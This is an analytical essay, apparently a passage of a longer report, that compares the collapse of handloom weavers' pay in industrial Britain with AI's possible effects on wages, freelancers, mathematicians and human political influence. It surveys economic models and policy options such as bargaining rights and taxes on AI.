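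This is close to how the power loom capped the price of handwoven cloth. But thirty interviews cannot show how common it is, and people may blame AI for a lower price when the cause is more competitors or a client with less money. Records of what clients paid for similar jobs over several years would be better evidence, and the study calls for research on prices.

Freelancers may also lose control of their work. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) argues that AI is shifting them from making things to checking what AI has made, and that this erodes their skills. It is a position paper, so it relies mostly on argument rather than measurement. The expertise theory suggests that the effect on pay would depend on how much expertise the checking requires. Spotting a subtle error in a legal translation may take as much knowledge as translating the document. If the client mostly wants the punctuation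 corrected, many more people could do it.

### Mathematicians

In mathematics, people may keep their posts while AI takes over much of the work they trained for. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) write in *Mathematics of the Future* that AI can now produce a decent new result within an hour, with little or no human help. They expect mathematicians to spend more time understanding, judging and explaining results. They also want universities to base hiring more on talks, discussions and oral examinations, and less on published papers.

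Younger mathematicians are worried about their academic careers. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs (researchers on temporary contracts after a PhD) at nearly 60 institutions. Of those asked, 69.9 per cent said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) adds that 76.3 per cent expected to find it harder to get an academic post.

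These are expectations, and they do not show that anyone's pay has fallen or that many people have left. The 69.9 per cent also includes anyone whose chance of staying dropped even slightly. The three researchers, who are early-career mathematicians, call the survey an informal temperature check and warn that their own views may have influenced it. They distributed it through colleagues, mailing lists and group chats, so people with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to answer. But a survey today might find more pessimism, because almost all the answers came in before OpenAI released solutions to more than 700 open problems on 6 October, and all of them came in before the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November.

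Research funding could be part of the explanation. *Before the Exodus?* (Azoulay, Sadun and Scur, 2026) surveyed 916 young biomedical scientists shortly after the US government began cutting and freezing research grants in early 2025. The share who thought they would probably stay in academia was 22 percentage points lower than six months before. The question mathematicians were asked about staying did not mention AI, so some of them may have had similar worries. But the cuts had begun well over a year earlier, so they are a poor explanation for a change during the summer of 2026.

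In their written comments, the mathematicians often connected AI with funding. One imagined an administrator choosing between $2,000 of AI use for a professor and $40,000 a year for a postdoc. As with the weavers, the AI can weaken the case for hiring a postdoc without doing everything a postdoc does, especially if the person who decides cares mostly about the number of papers.

Judging researchers by how many papers they publish could also cause a glut. If everyone uses AI to write more papers, each paper will count for less, and researchers may have to write still more to stand out. One respondent feared that a job would soon require dozens of papers "cranked out by people that don't fully understand them". Weavers faced the same problem when they responded to lower rates by weaving more cloth. Universities can escape it by judging candidates differently, as Etingof and Gerovitch propose,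 but the cloth merchants had no such reason to change how they paid weavers.

Some mathematicians have already lost part of what they liked about the job. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研：AI让七成研究生萌生退意* (2026), a Chinese news report on an MIT mathematics department survey, says that more than half of those who used AI for research did not enjoy it. Over three quarters of respondents felt less motivated. One had a couple of papers that were "essentially write-ups of AI-discovered proofs", which helped their CV but did not make them proud. Another would rather leave than do the "maximum AI" version of mathematics.

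Many of them pay for AI anyway. Of the 181 who said how they paid for a subscription, 62 per cent used their own money. DeepTech reports that about 17 per cent of all respondents had the most expensive version of ChatGPT, at $200 a month. Home weavers also had to pay for their own tools, but they might at least have chosen to use the loom.

The expertise theory does not settle what will happen to mathematicians' pay. If finding proofs was the hardest part of the job and AI takes it over, more people will be able to do the rest, and pay should fall. But making sense of a very long proof written by a machine may require even rarer knowledge. Some respondents thought the world might need more mathematicians to keep up with AI. Universities may also want someone to understand the new results but pay little for that work.

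### Four different outcomes

The table groups the cases by outcome.

| Outcome | Examples | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Job loss | Telephone operators and textile machine operators | Large falls in employment from 1980 to 2018, with trade probably responsible for part of them |
| Job loss | Young people seeking work in AI-exposed occupations | Less hiring in payroll data; AI's share of the blame is uncertain |
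| Job loss | Freelance translators and artists | Less work and lower earnings on online platforms |
| Survival with lower pay | Inventory clerks | Nearly three times as many workers, 13 per cent lower real hourly pay |
| Survival with lower pay | Freelancers whose clients use the same AI | Interviews; no series of prices |
| Survival with less control | Freelancers who check AI's work | Argument, with little measurement |
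| Survival with less control | Early-career mathematicians | Reports of lower motivation and fears about the future |
| Gain | Accounting clerks who kept their jobs | Higher real pay, though 31 per cent fewer workers |
| Gain | Web developers and some experienced employees | Higher earnings for the developers; slightly more employment for the employees |

The second outcome is the closest to what happened to the weavers, but the evidence that generative AI is causing it is still weak. The inventory clerks' pay fell before generative AI existed. So far, AI seems to have reduced the work available to newcomers and some freelancers more clearly than it has reduced the rate for each job. Rates may fall if clients learn how little time the work now takes.

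### Workers who are not on a payroll

None of these studies tracks rates, hours and control over work together for the same people, which makes changes in income easy to misread. For example, a freelancer whose annual earnings are steady may be doing twice as many jobs at half the price. If AI has also halved the time each job takes, she is no worse off, but otherwise she is working longer for the same money.

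Online platforms could supply part of the missing evidence, because they keep records of prices and completed jobs. Researchers would have to compare jobs of similar size and difficulty, since a falling average price might only mean that clients are asking for smaller jobs. Hours are harder to measure for people who work at home, and their control over their work is even harder to measure. Researchers could ask freelancers whether they can refuse AI-generated drafts, and whether they get less work after refusing.

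Payroll data alone would have given a very misleading picture of the cotton industry. A study of cotton mills' payrolls between 1806 and 1820 would have found that employment rose by 40 per cent and weekly wages rose slightly. It would have missed the handloom weavers, a much larger group whose pay had collapsed, because they were not on any factory's payroll.

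## Why did workers' pay recover, and could that happen again?

By the late 1830s, real wages in Britain were rising steadily, while the handloom weavers' trade was disappearing. Economists still disagree about how much pay had risen before then and what raised it afterwards. If pay recovered because new industries needed people, it may not recover in the same way from AI that can do the new work too.

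### Why Ricardo changed his mind

In 1819 David Ricardo told the House of Commons that "machinery did not lessen the demand for labour", in a speech that Acemoglu and Johnson quote. He withdrew this opinion two years later in "On Machinery", a chapter he added to the third edition of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*.

He originally thought that better machines would make goods cheaper for everyone while wages stayed the same. Suppose new machines let the same workers make four times as many stockings, but customers want only twice as many. Half the workers would lose their jobs, but their employer would still have the money that used to pay them, and would want to earn a profit by employing people to make something else.

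Ricardo now thought he had been wrong to assume that whatever raises profits also raises the total output that supports workers. He imagined a capitalist who farms and manufactures necessities with £20,000. Of this, £7,000 is in buildings and tools, and £13,000 pays a year's wages. One year the capitalist has half his men build a machine.

| | Normal year | Machine is built | Following year |
|---|---|---|---|
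| Spent on wages | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Food and necessities produced | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Owner's profit | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |

At the end of the second year the owner has a machine worth £7,500 and goods worth £7,500. After taking his usual £2,000, he has only £5,500 left for wages, so he can employ less than half as much labour as before. With the machine's help, those workers produce enough to replace their wages and give him the same profit. He is no poorer, so he has no reason to avoid using the machine. Ricardo concluded that workers' belief that machinery often harmed them was "not founded on prejudice and error".

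This example does not fit cotton very well, because it requires total output to fall, while Britain's yearly imports of raw cotton rose from 26 million pounds in the early 1790s to 300 million in the early 1830s. A shorter example near the end of the chapter is closer to what happened to the weavers. A farmer who employs a hundred men finds that he can grow more by giving the food of fifty of them to horses. Output rises, but the fifty men lose their jobs and may not find other work unless the farmer's extra income pays for more labour somewhere.

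*Ricardo on Machinery* (Freni and Salvadori, 2016) identifies two sets of assumptions under which the £20,000 example works, so the example does not hold for every machine. Ricardo wanted to prove only that machinery could harm workers. He still opposed discouraging it, because he expected that doing so would drive capital abroad, along with the demand for labour that capital created. He also thought that inventions usually arrived gradually, and that savings from higher profits would eventually employ as many people as before.

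Nobody knows exactly why Ricardo changed his mind. John Barton had made a similar argument in 1817, and Ricardo had rejected it in a letter to him. Acemoglu and Johnson think events influenced him more. Ricardo entered Parliament in 1819, sat on its committee on the Poor Laws and heard about the weavers' protests. Their explanation is plausible, but the chapter mentions cotton manufacturers only in passing and gives no evidence from weaving.

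### How much did living standards rise?

Estimates of the rise in British real wages between 1770 and 1833 range from 8 to 40 per cent, or about 0.1 to 0.5 per cent a year. The table shows these estimates, from Acemoglu and Johnson, alongside a comparison for slightly later dates from *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020). The two lowest estimates use wages compiled in *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution* (Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda, 2023).

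| Source of wages | Rise, 1770–1833 | Rise, 1780–1840 |
|---|---|---|
| Kelly and colleagues | 8% with Allen's prices, 13% with Clark's | – |
| Charles Feinstein | 21% | 12% with his own prices, 18% with Allen's |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | – | 35% |
| Gregory Clark | 40% | 46.5% |

The choice of wage series matters more here than the choice of price index. Switching from Allen's price index to Clark's, which treats bread differently, adds five percentage points to the first estimate, while switching from Feinstein's wages to Clark's adds nineteen. Each economy-wide wage series combines pay from very different jobs and places, and good records exist for only some of them.

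The pessimists, Feinstein and Allen, find little improvement in real wages before the 1820s. Allen uses Feinstein's money wages with his own price index. Clark is the most optimistic. Acemoglu and Johnson prefer Allen's prices, while Crafts sees no good reason to prefer the wage data of either Clark or Humphries and Weisdorf.

Kelly and colleagues reject the idea that living standards stagnated, yet their wage series gives the smallest national rise. This seems to be because real wages, by their estimates, rose sharply in the industrialising north but fell in the south. For example, if everyone started on the same wage, and a third of workers gained 50 per cent while the rest lost 13 per cent, average pay would rise by only 8 per cent. Their series uses farm wages, so it can show that Lancashire farm labourers gained from industry, but it would miss nearby weavers whose pay had collapsed.

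Crafts argues that the more important puzzle is why the economy grew so slowly. Output per worker rose by only 16 per cent between 1770 and 1820, and real wages, even on Allen's figures, rose by 12 per cent. Population was growing about three times as fast as before 1770. Crafts estimates that in earlier times such rapid population growth would have cut real wages by about a quarter, so he considers even a small rise quite a good result.

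He also disputes Allen's finding that labour's share of national income fell from 55.8 per cent in 1800 to 44.4 per cent in 1860. Crafts starts from the same figure and gets 60.2 per cent for 1860. The difference comes from the prices used to adjust wages:

labour share = (money wage ÷ price of what the country produces) ÷ output per worker

Allen used the prices of what workers bought, because there were not yet yearly figures for the prices of everything Britain produced. Cotton cloth and other exports were becoming much cheaper, but workers spent heavily on food, so their wages rose more slowly when measured in bread than in British output. Crafts finds that profits did take a larger share of income by 1860 (31.3 per cent, compared with 17.2 per cent in 1770), though mainly at the expense of landowners.

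The prices of what families bought are the right ones for judging whether they were better off, but Crafts's method is better for judging whether machines shifted income from labour to capital. That method weakens the case for treating the whole industrial revolution as a precedent for AI, but it doesn't show that the weavers fared any better. Cotton accounted for less than a tenth of GDP in the 1810s, so pay in the industry could collapse without changing labour's share of national income very much.

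### Who benefited, and when?

Real wages began to rise in the 1810s on Clark's figures, and in the mid-to-late 1820s on Feinstein's and Allen's. Acemoglu and Johnson report wide agreement that real wages grew steadily from the mid or late 1830s. According to Econlib, an economics website, the remaining pessimists see no marked improvement in living standards until the 1840s or 1850s. One reason to accept a later date is that higher wages did not buy clean water or sewers. In some parts of Manchester, 7,095 people shared 33 privies, about 215 people to each.

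A weaver who started in 1800, aged 20, would have been 57 in 1837. If he was still weaving, the general rise in wages didn't help him, because the price of his cloth kept falling. A younger weaver could gain by leaving, since a factory job at the average wage of 1820 would have paid 65 per cent more than weaving did in 1830. But that factory wage was only about half of what weavers had earned in 1806, and Acemoglu and Johnson find that cotton factory workers' real pay hardly rose between about 1820 and 1850. Most weaving families benefited from the recovery through their children, who found better work.

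### What raised pay?

Acemoglu and Johnson attribute the recovery in pay mostly to new tasks. The Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened in 1830, and railways and heavy industry went on to create new kinds of work. Unlike power looms, which let mills make the same cloth with fewer workers, railways needed drivers, signalmen and clerks. American methods of standardising parts gave unskilled workers new technical jobs, and factories hired people for design, repair, maintenance and record-keeping.

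The dates only partly fit this explanation. Acemoglu and Johnson say that new tasks were not widespread until after about 1850, by which time real wages had been rising for over a decade. Faster productivity growth probably helped. Crafts calculates that total factor productivity, the part of output that more workers, capital and land cannot explain, grew by 0.6 to 0.8 per cent a year between 1830 and 1860, as steam power spread. Ricardo's prediction that savings would eventually create more jobs may also have come true. Nobody in this debate has counted the people who worked in new tasks, so it is hard to separate the effect of new tasks from that of ordinary investment.

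Political changes came too late to have started the recovery. The reform of 1832 left most working men without a vote, and many in the towns could not vote until 1867. Unions had been free to seek higher wages since 1824, yet the real pay of cotton factory workers barely rose for another 25 years. Parliament did not give unions secure legal status until 1871. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that unions and voters then helped wages keep up with profits. This is reasonable, but they do not estimate how much of the rise was due to either.

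Factory laws may have had a more direct effect on adults' pay. From 1833 Parliament limited children's hours in textile mills, which made children less useful as cheap substitutes for their parents. But families also lost the wages their children would have earned in those hours. The clearest benefits were to health and childhood, which wage series do not measure.

Most likely, demand for labour grew first, and unions, votes and laws later improved the terms on which people worked. A union would have found it much harder to raise weavers' pay in 1835 than engine drivers' pay in 1875, because railway companies needed more drivers every year and had no machine to replace them.

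### Does recovery need work that machines cannot do?

In a June 1821 letter, Ricardo wrote that if machines could do all the work people then did, there would be "no demand for labour". Restrepo, an economist who also sits on an advisory council at the AI company Anthropic, reaches a different conclusion in *We Won't be Missed* (2025).

His model has two main assumptions. First, AI becomes able to do every kind of work with some finite amount of computing power, or "compute". For physical work, compute includes the machines and energy the AI needs. Second, the supply of compute grows without limit.

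Restrepo divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Bottleneck work is essential to growth. Unless the amount of it keeps increasing, the economy stops growing or the price of that work rises without limit. He suggests it might include producing energy, feeding people, science and national security. Supplementary work, perhaps including the arts, hospitality and design, is valuable, but the economy can keep growing with a fixed amount of it.

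If humans alone did a bottleneck task, its price would rise as the rest of the economy grew, until it was worth using compute for it. AI therefore ends up doing every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it as well. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human, but only where people do it for less than the compute would cost.

In either case an employer will not pay a person more than it would cost to replace them with compute. For people who work alongside AI on the same tasks, competition between employers brings the wage up to that level:

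wage = output from one unit of compute × units needed to replace the worker

This resembles the ceiling that power looms put on handweavers' earnings. In Restrepo's model, however, the amount of compute needed to replace a person eventually stops falling. Extra compute also never loses its value, because each new unit adds as much output as the last. Anyone who uses compute to replace a worker therefore gives up whatever else it could have produced.

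Suppose an economy has 100 workers, and it takes 10 units of compute to replace each of them. One unit produces £3,000 of output a year, so each worker earns £30,000 and together they earn £3 million.

| Units of compute | Total output | Each worker's pay | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | £6 million | £30,000 | 50% |
| 9,000 | £30 million | £30,000 | 10% |
| 99,000 | £300 million | £30,000 | 1% |

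Output grows fiftyfold while pay stays the same. Labour's share tends to zero because compute keeps growing and the number of people does not. In the last row, the economy would lose only 1 per cent of its output if everyone stopped work, so by the withdrawal test people would hardly matter, even though their pay had not fallen.

Restrepo also argues that total wages would be no lower than in an economy without AI, because workers could always set up a zone where they produced things the old way. If they earned less outside the zone than they could produce inside it, moving some of them into it would raise total output, which is impossible if a competitive economy already uses everyone as productively as it can. This argument applies only to workers as a group, so pay in a single trade could still collapse as the weavers' did.

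In this basic version, pay cannot keep rising with output. Restrepo adds a version in which AI also does scientific research. Each discovery makes both people and compute more productive, so his equations imply that wages would keep growing, though more slowly than output. Pay could then recover even if AI could do everything humans can. But this would depend on workers being paid the full market value of their work, which they would have very little power to insist on.

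The transition could be rough. If compute is the scarce factor, AI takes over tasks gradually and total wages rise throughout. If the bottleneck is instead new AI methods, jobs change suddenly. People who do the last tasks that AI cannot do may earn very high wages, but those wages drop as soon as AI learns to do those tasks. The weavers' high wages in their golden age were also a premium for work that machines could not yet do.

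### What could make workers poorer?

In *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo's chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) are less confident that workers would gain. They point out that materials such as rare earth minerals may limit production however much compute there is. In the example, if shortages cut the output of a unit of compute from £3,000 to £1,000, the wage would fall to £10,000.

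Restrepo accepts that his argument about the zone fails if people have to compete with AI for other scarce resources. He replies that AI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and that the total income from wages and such resources would still rise. But that total could rise without helping people who own no land, just as the rent a landlord collected in 1830 did not help the handweaver who paid it.

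Thompson and colleagues also question whether workers would receive the full value of what they add. The owners of AI systems might gain enough political power to change how income is distributed. Cotton employers did something similar on a smaller scale when they agreed not to hire each other's workers. Restrepo's comparison also starts from an economy with no compute rather than from today's, so it cannot rule out a fall in wages between now and full automation.

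Thompson and colleagues also object that people watch sport partly because they care about human struggle and achievement, so no amount of compute could replace an athlete. They do not think this undermines Restrepo's conclusions about growth. Separately, they note that his model leaves out the tendency of richer people to spend a larger share of their income on things like entertainment, education and healthcare. If people kept wanting humans to do some of that work, its pay could rise with everyone's income, and labour's share might never reach zero. Nobody knows how many people could live on such work.

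The last row of the example may also be a long way off. Restrepo cites a 2023 estimate that the world's computers could perform about 10²¹ operations a second, and estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ for a human brain. On those figures, all the computers then in existence matched only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. Thompson and colleagues report that annual improvement in microprocessors slowed from 52 per cent around 2000 to 4 per cent in 2015–18. But they also find that better algorithms improved language models between 2014 and 2023 as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have, so AI could still progress quickly even if chips improve slowly.

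### Can a falling labour share raise wages?

A shrinking share of a growing total can still be a larger amount. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, start from a simple identity:

average hourly wage = labour share × output per hour

Suppose an hour of work produces £50 and labour gets 60 per cent, so the wage is £30. Automation then reduces labour's share to 55 per cent. The wage rises to £33 if output rises to £60 an hour, but falls to £28.60 if output rises only to £52.

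Autor and Kausik prove that, in a competitive economy with constant returns to scale (where doubling both labour and capital doubles output), the labour share that gives the highest wage depends only on capital per worker. While the labour share is above that level, moving more tasks to machines raises wages, because output grows enough to make up for workers' smaller share, but once the share is below it, moving more tasks lowers wages. The theorem therefore gives no reason to welcome a labour share that keeps falling towards zero while capital per worker stays the same.

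They estimate that labour's share is still above the level at which wages would be highest in the United States and eleven other rich countries. In the United States, a 1 per cent fall in the share (from 60 to 59.4 per cent, say) would raise wages by 2.4 per cent. They attribute about 16 per cent of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling share, and most of the rest to better technology and more capital per worker.

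These numbers are much less reliable than the theorem. For the other eleven countries, Autor and Kausik had to pool the data and estimate one common relationship, and the estimate is imprecise. The formula also uses the logarithm of capital per hour of work, so the result depends on the units. If American capital were counted in thousands of dollars instead of dollars, with the other estimates unchanged, that logarithm would be negative and the formula would predict that a falling share lowers wages.

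Their result also depends on why labour's share is falling. Autor and Kausik expect wages to fall if companies are using market power to keep more of the income, because output then does not rise to compensate. So a falling labour share is a warning sign mainly when real pay is also falling or flat. The weavers' share of cotton wages and their real earnings fell together.

### Do lower wages stop automation?

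One reason to expect pay to recover is that automation might limit itself. As displaced workers compete for jobs, wages fall, and employers have less reason to replace workers with machines. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) finds that this limits automation only up to a point.

In one economic model, several identical companies sell to customers who include their own workers. A company that replaces a worker with AI keeps the whole saving. The worker then spends less, but the lost sales are spread across all the companies. Because each company ignores the sales its rivals lose, it automates until the saving from replacing one more worker no longer covers its own share of the lost sales and the growing cost of fitting AI into its work.

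Suppose seven companies each pay workers £100 for a task AI can do for £30. In one of the paper's illustrative cases, displaced workers replace 30 per cent of their lost income, and workers spend half their income on these companies' products. Automating a task then saves a company £70 and reduces the seven companies' total sales by £35, but the company that automates loses only £5 of those sales. Under the paper's assumption about the cost of fitting AI in, each company automates 65 per cent of its tasks, although profits would be highest if all seven automated only 35 per cent. Workers and owners are both worse off than they would be at 35 per cent.

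The next table applies the same formulas at lower wages, treating each wage as given.

| Wage per task | Saving from AI | Company's own lost sales | Tasks each company automates | Best rate for all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £100 | £70 | £5 | 65% | 35% |
| £60 | £30 | £3 | 27% | 9% |
| £31 | £1 | £1.55 | 0% | 0% |

Lower wages reduce automation, but companies still automate too much until wages fall almost to the cost of AI. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call this outcome a "Pyrrhic resolution" because it leaves the remaining workers earning little more than the machines cost. The handweavers likewise kept their work at wages close to the cost of machine weaving.

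The part about lost sales fits the cotton industry poorly. Mill owners sold much of their cloth abroad, and weavers must have bought only a small part of the cloth produced, so ruining the weavers did the owners little damage. The trap is more likely in an economy where AI displaces many kinds of workers at once and companies depend on them as customers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that layoffs were not yet large enough to cause it when they wrote.

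Their result depends on the assumption that displaced workers do not fully replace their lost income and that owners do not spend enough to make up the difference. If displaced workers moved into better-paid jobs, sales would rise and companies would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this could happen, possibly through skilled jobs in data centres and energy, but they note that workers displaced in earlier waves usually suffered large and lasting losses of income.

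## What follows for gradual disempowerment and for policy on AI?

The history of the handloom weavers shows that a group can lose its income and influence while its members still have work. It is not an example of people losing control to machines, because everyone who gained from the weavers' decline was human. The most important difference for policy may be that nineteenth-century employers went on to need workers for other jobs, while employers who use AI might not.

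### Which parts of the argument do the weavers support?

The weavers' history is good evidence for the early steps of the argument by Kulveit and colleagues, in which people lose influence as economies and states stop needing them. It gives little support to the last step, in which the loss becomes irreversible.

In 1820 handweavers still made most of Britain's cotton cloth, yet they could not stop employers from cutting their pay. The industry was growing fast, so anyone who looked only at output and employment would have missed what was happening to the weavers. Kulveit and colleagues expect that apparent prosperity would similarly hide people's loss of influence if AI made an economy boom. Competition among employers was enough to drive down the weavers' pay without anyone plotting against them.

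The weavers also give some support to the claim that lost income and lost political voice reinforce each other. They lacked the savings to hold out in a strike and the votes to make Parliament set a minimum rate. *The Oligarchs Charter*, published by La Vie des idées, quotes a line from the campaign for male suffrage: "It is because you are unrepresented that you have no property." But most weavers had never had the vote, even when they were prosperous, so their history shows more clearly how a lack of political power can keep people poor than how poverty takes political power away.

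Nothing that happened to the handloom weavers resembles a permanent loss of human control. People owned the power looms, and other people bought the cheaper cloth. Mills and railways needed workers, and Parliament later extended the vote and protected unions. The weavers' history also offers no test of Kulveit and colleagues' claims about culture, or of their fear that AI systems would follow harmful incentives more effectively than people do.

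### Do the differences make AI the harder case?

Kulveit and colleagues would reply that these differences are the reason to worry. Past governments and economies needed people, however badly they treated them, and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet people's basic needs. Governments also needed human soldiers and police, who could refuse orders, although the shootings at Chatterton in 1826 showed that this was never a reliable protection. A government with automated forces would not depend on human soldiers' willingness to obey.

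*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a related danger that Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call the "intelligence curse". The name comes from the resource curse, the theory that countries rich in oil or minerals tend to have worse government and fewer civil liberties. If companies could create wealth just by renting AI workers, every industry might come to resemble the oil industry.

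*Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a tax on AI use. It gives Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples of states that depend on oil revenue, and says that most citizens of such states live in abject poverty. That is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose citizens are fairly well off but have little say in how they are governed. Those two countries are better examples of relative disempowerment.

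### Could owners and voters keep control?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a blog post that its author calls very rough, argues that human wages could disappear without humanity as a whole losing economic power. If AI systems earned no wages, all income would go to the owners of capital, who are human. If they did earn wages, competition among them might push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax the rest. The post therefore expects a small number of owners, executives and officials to end up with power. It estimates that humanity losing power while AI does what its developers intend is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

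The weavers' history better fits the version of gradual disempowerment in which a few people keep control and most lose their influence. People owned the power looms, but that didn't help the weavers who owned none. It might make little practical difference to most people whether they lost their influence to machines or to a few hundred other people, although a small human elite would in principle be easier to remove.

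Owners may also lose their position. Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument by Beren Millidge that capital does not preserve power when technology changes quickly. England's landed aristocrats held a very strong position when the industrial revolution began, and they still lost power to entrepreneurs. A commenter on *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* imagines monkeys who own index funds in a human economy. Companies and governments keep bidding for their forest until the monkeys have to sell, and the monkeys then go broke paying rent. The analogy overstates the danger, since people can hire AI to manage their money and the monkeys have no equivalent, but owners who do not understand the economy would still depend on whoever does.

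The other reply is that people will still have the vote. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, argues that the remedies for most kinds of disempowerment are political, because people will keep the power to elect representatives and regulate AI. There is some encouragement in the historical record, since established democracies with a GDP above $10,000 per person have hardly ever been overturned, according to Kenworthy's *Capitalism, inequality, and democracy*.

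But all those democracies needed their workers. Boston Review's *The deep structure of democratic crisis* argues that industrial economies were good for democracy partly because labour unions supported a pro-democracy coalition, which has since broken up. If so, the survival of rich democracies is weaker evidence about a country where hardly anyone works.

People could also keep their votes while deciding less and less, so the survival of elections would not rule out disempowerment. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how this might happen. Public debate looks slow and erratic, so officials delegate more decisions to AI. People then lose the skills they would need to challenge those decisions, which makes further delegation look sensible. This is a theoretical argument about the year 2049, and a government could interrupt the process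 at several points, for example by training officials to do the work themselves.

### Would people put up with it?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Petr Jedlička argues that gradual scenarios treat people as passive. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down, such as strikes, protests and political backlash. He expects conflict between people whose livelihoods depend on the AI industry and people displaced by AI. He also expects countries to adopt AI at different speeds, which would make a uniform, worldwide loss of control less likely.

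Jedlička's examples include the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811–12, and the Swing rioters, who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. The handloom weavers are an equally good example of resistance, but nothing they tried stopped their pay from falling. Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived and that nothing guarantees that societies will correct themselves. His criticism is a good reason to doubt that people would slide smoothly into disempowerment, but a weaker reason to expect that they would win if they resisted.

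The Luddites lost partly because there were few of them. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* estimates that at most a few thousand people were active, in a textile industry that employed up to a million. The government sent about 12,000 soldiers against them and made machine-breaking punishable by death. Most people, meanwhile, could expect cheaper goods.

AI threatens lawyers, doctors, accountants and writers, who make up a much larger share of the population than skilled textile workers did and have far more influence over politics and the media. Transformer nevertheless expects their resistance to fail, because cheap legal advice, for instance, would benefit many more people than it harmed. That could change if AI threatened most people's jobs at once, since losing a £30,000 salary would far outweigh saving £200 on a will.

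Resistance can help workers even if it doesn't stop a machine. Schneider and Vipond (2023), in *The Past and Future of Work*, give the example of dockers, whose jobs container shipping threatened by the 1970s. In some countries strong unions resisted layoffs for decades. Dockers could close a port by walking out together, but the weavers were too scattered to shut down the cotton trade.

### How much can one case prove?

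The handloom weavers are famous partly because they suffered so much, so their history can show how wages in a trade might collapse before the number of workers falls, but not how often this happens.

Schneider and Vipond think history can improve forecasts about automation if people choose suitable comparisons. An economist in 1750 with modern statistical methods and excellent data on the previous few decades would not have foreseen the next hundred years. Studies of office computers may be just as misleading about AI. Schneider and Vipond consider the first industrial revolution the closest parallel, and perhaps the only one on the right scale, because its machines replaced human muscle and dexterity as AI may replace thinking.

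That is a good argument for studying the period, but it assumes that AI will have effects on the same scale, and it does not show that the weavers were typical. Schneider and Vipond point out that researchers have measured technological unemployment in only a handful of cases, and the results vary. American telephone operators who lost their jobs to automatic switching left the labour market or moved into worse-paid work. Steamships needed fewer skilled sailors but created jobs for engineers, and average pay was 40 per cent higher than on sailing ships. According to Schneider and Vipond, popular books about automation usually mention such changes briefly and end happily. Relying on the weavers alone would bias the account towards pessimism.

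### Minimum pay and bargaining rights

Britain's Employment Rights Act 2025 lets the government set up a body in which unions and employers negotiate pay for adult social care in England. Ministers can then make the agreement binding on the whole sector. John Fielden's 1835 plan for the weavers had much the same purpose.

Care work suits such a rule because machines still cannot do most of it. In a job that AI can do, a minimum wage has the same weakness as Fielden's plan, because there is less room to raise wages each time the machine gets cheaper. Employers and unions can also bargain over how AI is used, as American screenwriters did in their 2023 strike. But if human labour were no longer needed, a minimum wage would cover hardly anyone and a strike would cost employers almost nothing.

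### Compensating the people AI replaces

Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, propose taxing the workers who gain most from AI to compensate those who lose. Their model has three kinds of worker: those AI can replace, such as translators and routine coders; those who build AI; and those who use AI but can't be replaced by it, such as nurses and managers.

As AI gets cheaper, the replaceable workers' pay falls with its price, as the weavers' did with the cost of machine weaving. The third group's pay rises in line with GDP, and the AI builders' pay rises faster. While AI is still taking over the replaceable workers' tasks, the gap follows a simple rule:

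builders' wage ÷ replaceable workers' wage = (constant × AI productivity)^(1 ÷ builders' share of AI's labour costs)

If builders account for half of AI's labour costs, doubling AI's productivity quadruples the wage ratio, regardless of how many workers are in each group.

Suppose the government wants to keep each replaceable worker's income at £30,000, and there is one AI builder for every such worker. The wages below are invented.

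| Stage | Replaceable worker's wage | AI builder's wage | Tax on the builder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | £30,000 | £40,000 | 0% |
| Early | £24,000 | £48,000 | 12.5% |
| Middle | £18,000 | £60,000 | 20% |
| Late | £15,000 | £150,000 | 10% |

The tax rate rises at first and then falls, because the builders' pay eventually grows much faster than the shortfall. If the government instead wanted replaceable workers to share equally in economic growth, the rate would have to keep rising.

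The model assumes that people work just as much however heavily they are taxed, which makes redistribution look easier than it is. It also assumes that AI needs human builders. If AI could build itself, the builders' wages would fall too, and the money for redistribution would have to come from taxing owners. Jackson and Kanik consider a tax on the profits of a company with a monopoly on AI. Those profits are too small to compensate everyone at first but become large enough later.

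Some AI companies accept the general idea. Jackson and Kanik quote OpenAI's suggestion to rely more on taxes on capital gains and corporate income, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who expects "taxes on people like me, and maybe specifically on the AI companies". A universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, would be simpler than compensating particular workers, since officials would not have to decide whose job AI had taken.

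### Would people become dependent on the state?

Income support has a great advantage over minimum wages, because it could continue even if nobody had a job. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that it could make people politically weaker. If a government taxed AI instead of wages and handed out the proceeds, people would need the government much more than it needed them. Redistribution would solve the economic problem by making people depend entirely on the state, while AI might be making the state less responsive to them.

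Britain's poor faced something like this in 1834, when Parliament decided to end parish allowances and most of the people who lived on them had no vote.

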